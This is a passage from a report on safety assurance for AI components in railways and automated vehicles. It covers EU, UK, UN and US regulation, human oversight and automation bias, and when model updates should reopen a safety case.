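Josh H and colleagues propose narrowing the problem by analysing safety one route at a time, much as drivers learn routes. They derive a measurable requirement from an operating rule. British drivers should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means from about 220 to 440 metres away. In a small check with images taken 400 metres from green signals, a detector trained on a public railway dataset produced no valid detection. The dataset's makers had concentrated on obstacles and track, so the failure reflects a mismatch between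 data and task more than the limits of railway AI. Analysing each route separately makes such mismatches easier to find, but the railway then needs new evidence for every line it adds.

### Who must show that the whole operation is safe

A company that makes a significant change to a mainline railway in the EU must use the common safety method to show that the change is safe. Even if it buys a model with excellent test results, it remains responsible for assessing what attendants and drivers do with the model's output.

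The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider that develops an AI system and the deployer that uses it. An AI safety component counts as high-risk if it belongs to a product that needs outside approval under certain EU laws. The provider must then design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Awareness of automation bias is weak protection, because a railway could brief every attendant on it and still find that they overlook most of the people its AI camera misses. Trials with dummies would be much better evidence that oversight is effective.

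These duties do not apply directly to AI in approved trains and cars. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's AI requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products under existing rail and vehicle law. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but does not mention railways, so a platform camera might fall outside both the list and the rules for regulated products. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

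Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to covering a whole road operation. A developer authorised to put a self-driving vehicle on the road must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. In a case like Austin, the operator would be responsible for the agent's training and workload, and the developer for a car that acts on a wrong answer. It is less clear who would be responsible for a badly worded question. One company may hold both roles, but if two companies split them, each needs the other's assumptions in writing. The scheme still depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government set a target of bringing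 it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

United Nations rules on automated driving put the main burden on the manufacturer. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel global technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a summary of the negotiations. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems that cover the full life of the driving system, according to UN News (2026).

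NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes both texts as adopted on 24 June 2026. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on that date, but Regulation 185 must still pass a six-month objection period, which began when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object in that time, so it cannot be in force before late January 2027.

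The first versions left out remote assistance, among other subjects, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Working papers for an October 2026 meeting in Sydney begin to address it. Britain suggested considering requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support does not arrive. The European Commission proposed dividing duties between operators and manufacturers, and requiring a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Both proposals would be relevant to a repeat of the San Francisco power cut, but neither is yet a rule.

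In the United States, no federal rule requires a company to show in advance that its remote assistance is safe. NHTSA can investigate defects and oversee recalls, while states control licensing and traffic law. The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September 2026 keeps this division and creates no binding obligations (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). But it notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may be evidence of a safety defect, so illegally passing a school bus can become a federal matter.

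NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017. The planned chapters include remote assistance, safety management and safety cases, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency will take comments until 31 July 2027. Separately, NHTSA began work in March 2026 on binding performance requirements for automated driving. By law, these must be objective, with tests that a manufacturer can carry out. Such requirements suit braking for a pedestrian better than the work of a remote assistance team under difficult conditions.

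Senator Markey's office (2026) announced in March that he would introduce a bill setting standards for remote agents' location, qualifications and transmission delay, and creating reporting duties. Limits on location and delay would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. The reporting duties would help more if they covered how often agents' answers are wrong.

### When a change should reopen the case

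A change should reopen a safety case if it could make one of its claims or assumptions false, however small the change looks to the people making it. The table applies this test to the departure check.

| Change | What it could make false | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model | The miss rate for one of the three groups | All 900 test encounters, then the dummy trials after a few months of service |
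| A manager asks for fewer false alarms | The miss rates | The 900 encounters at the new threshold |
| One attendant covers two platforms | The 40% limit on overlooked people | Dummy trials at the busiest hour |
| A new rule allows overrides by phone | The claim that only genuine staff can release a train | The hazard analysis, with a team trying to deceive the person who answers |
| A new waiting room narrows the platform | The limits on crowding and camera view | Tests on that platform |
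| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | Probably nothing | Nothing, but someone records why |

The software release behind Waymo's school bus recall showed that retesting a component alone is not always enough. After retraining the camera's model, the supplier should also test complete departures, from the closing of the doors to the train's first movement.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a railway lets the supplier release any update without review if its miss rate is no more than 10% higher than the previous version's. Ten such updates could raise a miss rate of 1% to 2.6%. The supplier should compare each version with the one in the approved safety case. The common safety method similarly requires a company deciding whether a change is significant to consider recent related changes that it judged insignificant.

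Regulators have tried to avoid a full reassessment for every update. Under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned for in the original assessment need not trigger a new one. In the United States, NHTSA found fixed conditions impractical for driverless vehicles exempt from some of its equipment standards, so it now attaches operating terms that it can revise as the technology develops or problems appear. Under this arrangement, Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). This flexibility is sensible if the agency tightens the terms as readily as it relaxes them.

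Automation can shorten the technical part of a reassessment. In safe.trAIn's process, software runs many of the model tests after each change and puts the results into the safety case. Software cannot test the attendants this way, because they may take months to come to rely on a new version. A railway could release the update at three stations first, repeat the dummy trials there, and extend the update to the rest of the line only if attendants still notice enough of what the model misses.

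Some assumptions fail even when nobody decides to change anything, so the railway also needs indicators that give warning before an accident. The European Commission tested such indicators on recorded driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Distinguishing recorded crashes from normal driving is easier than predicting future crashes, but the same approach could work on a platform. The railway could record how long attendants take to clear each alert. If the typical time fell from six seconds to one, attendants would probably have stopped checking the gap, and the railway should repeat the dummy trials even though the model, staffing and rule book had not changed.
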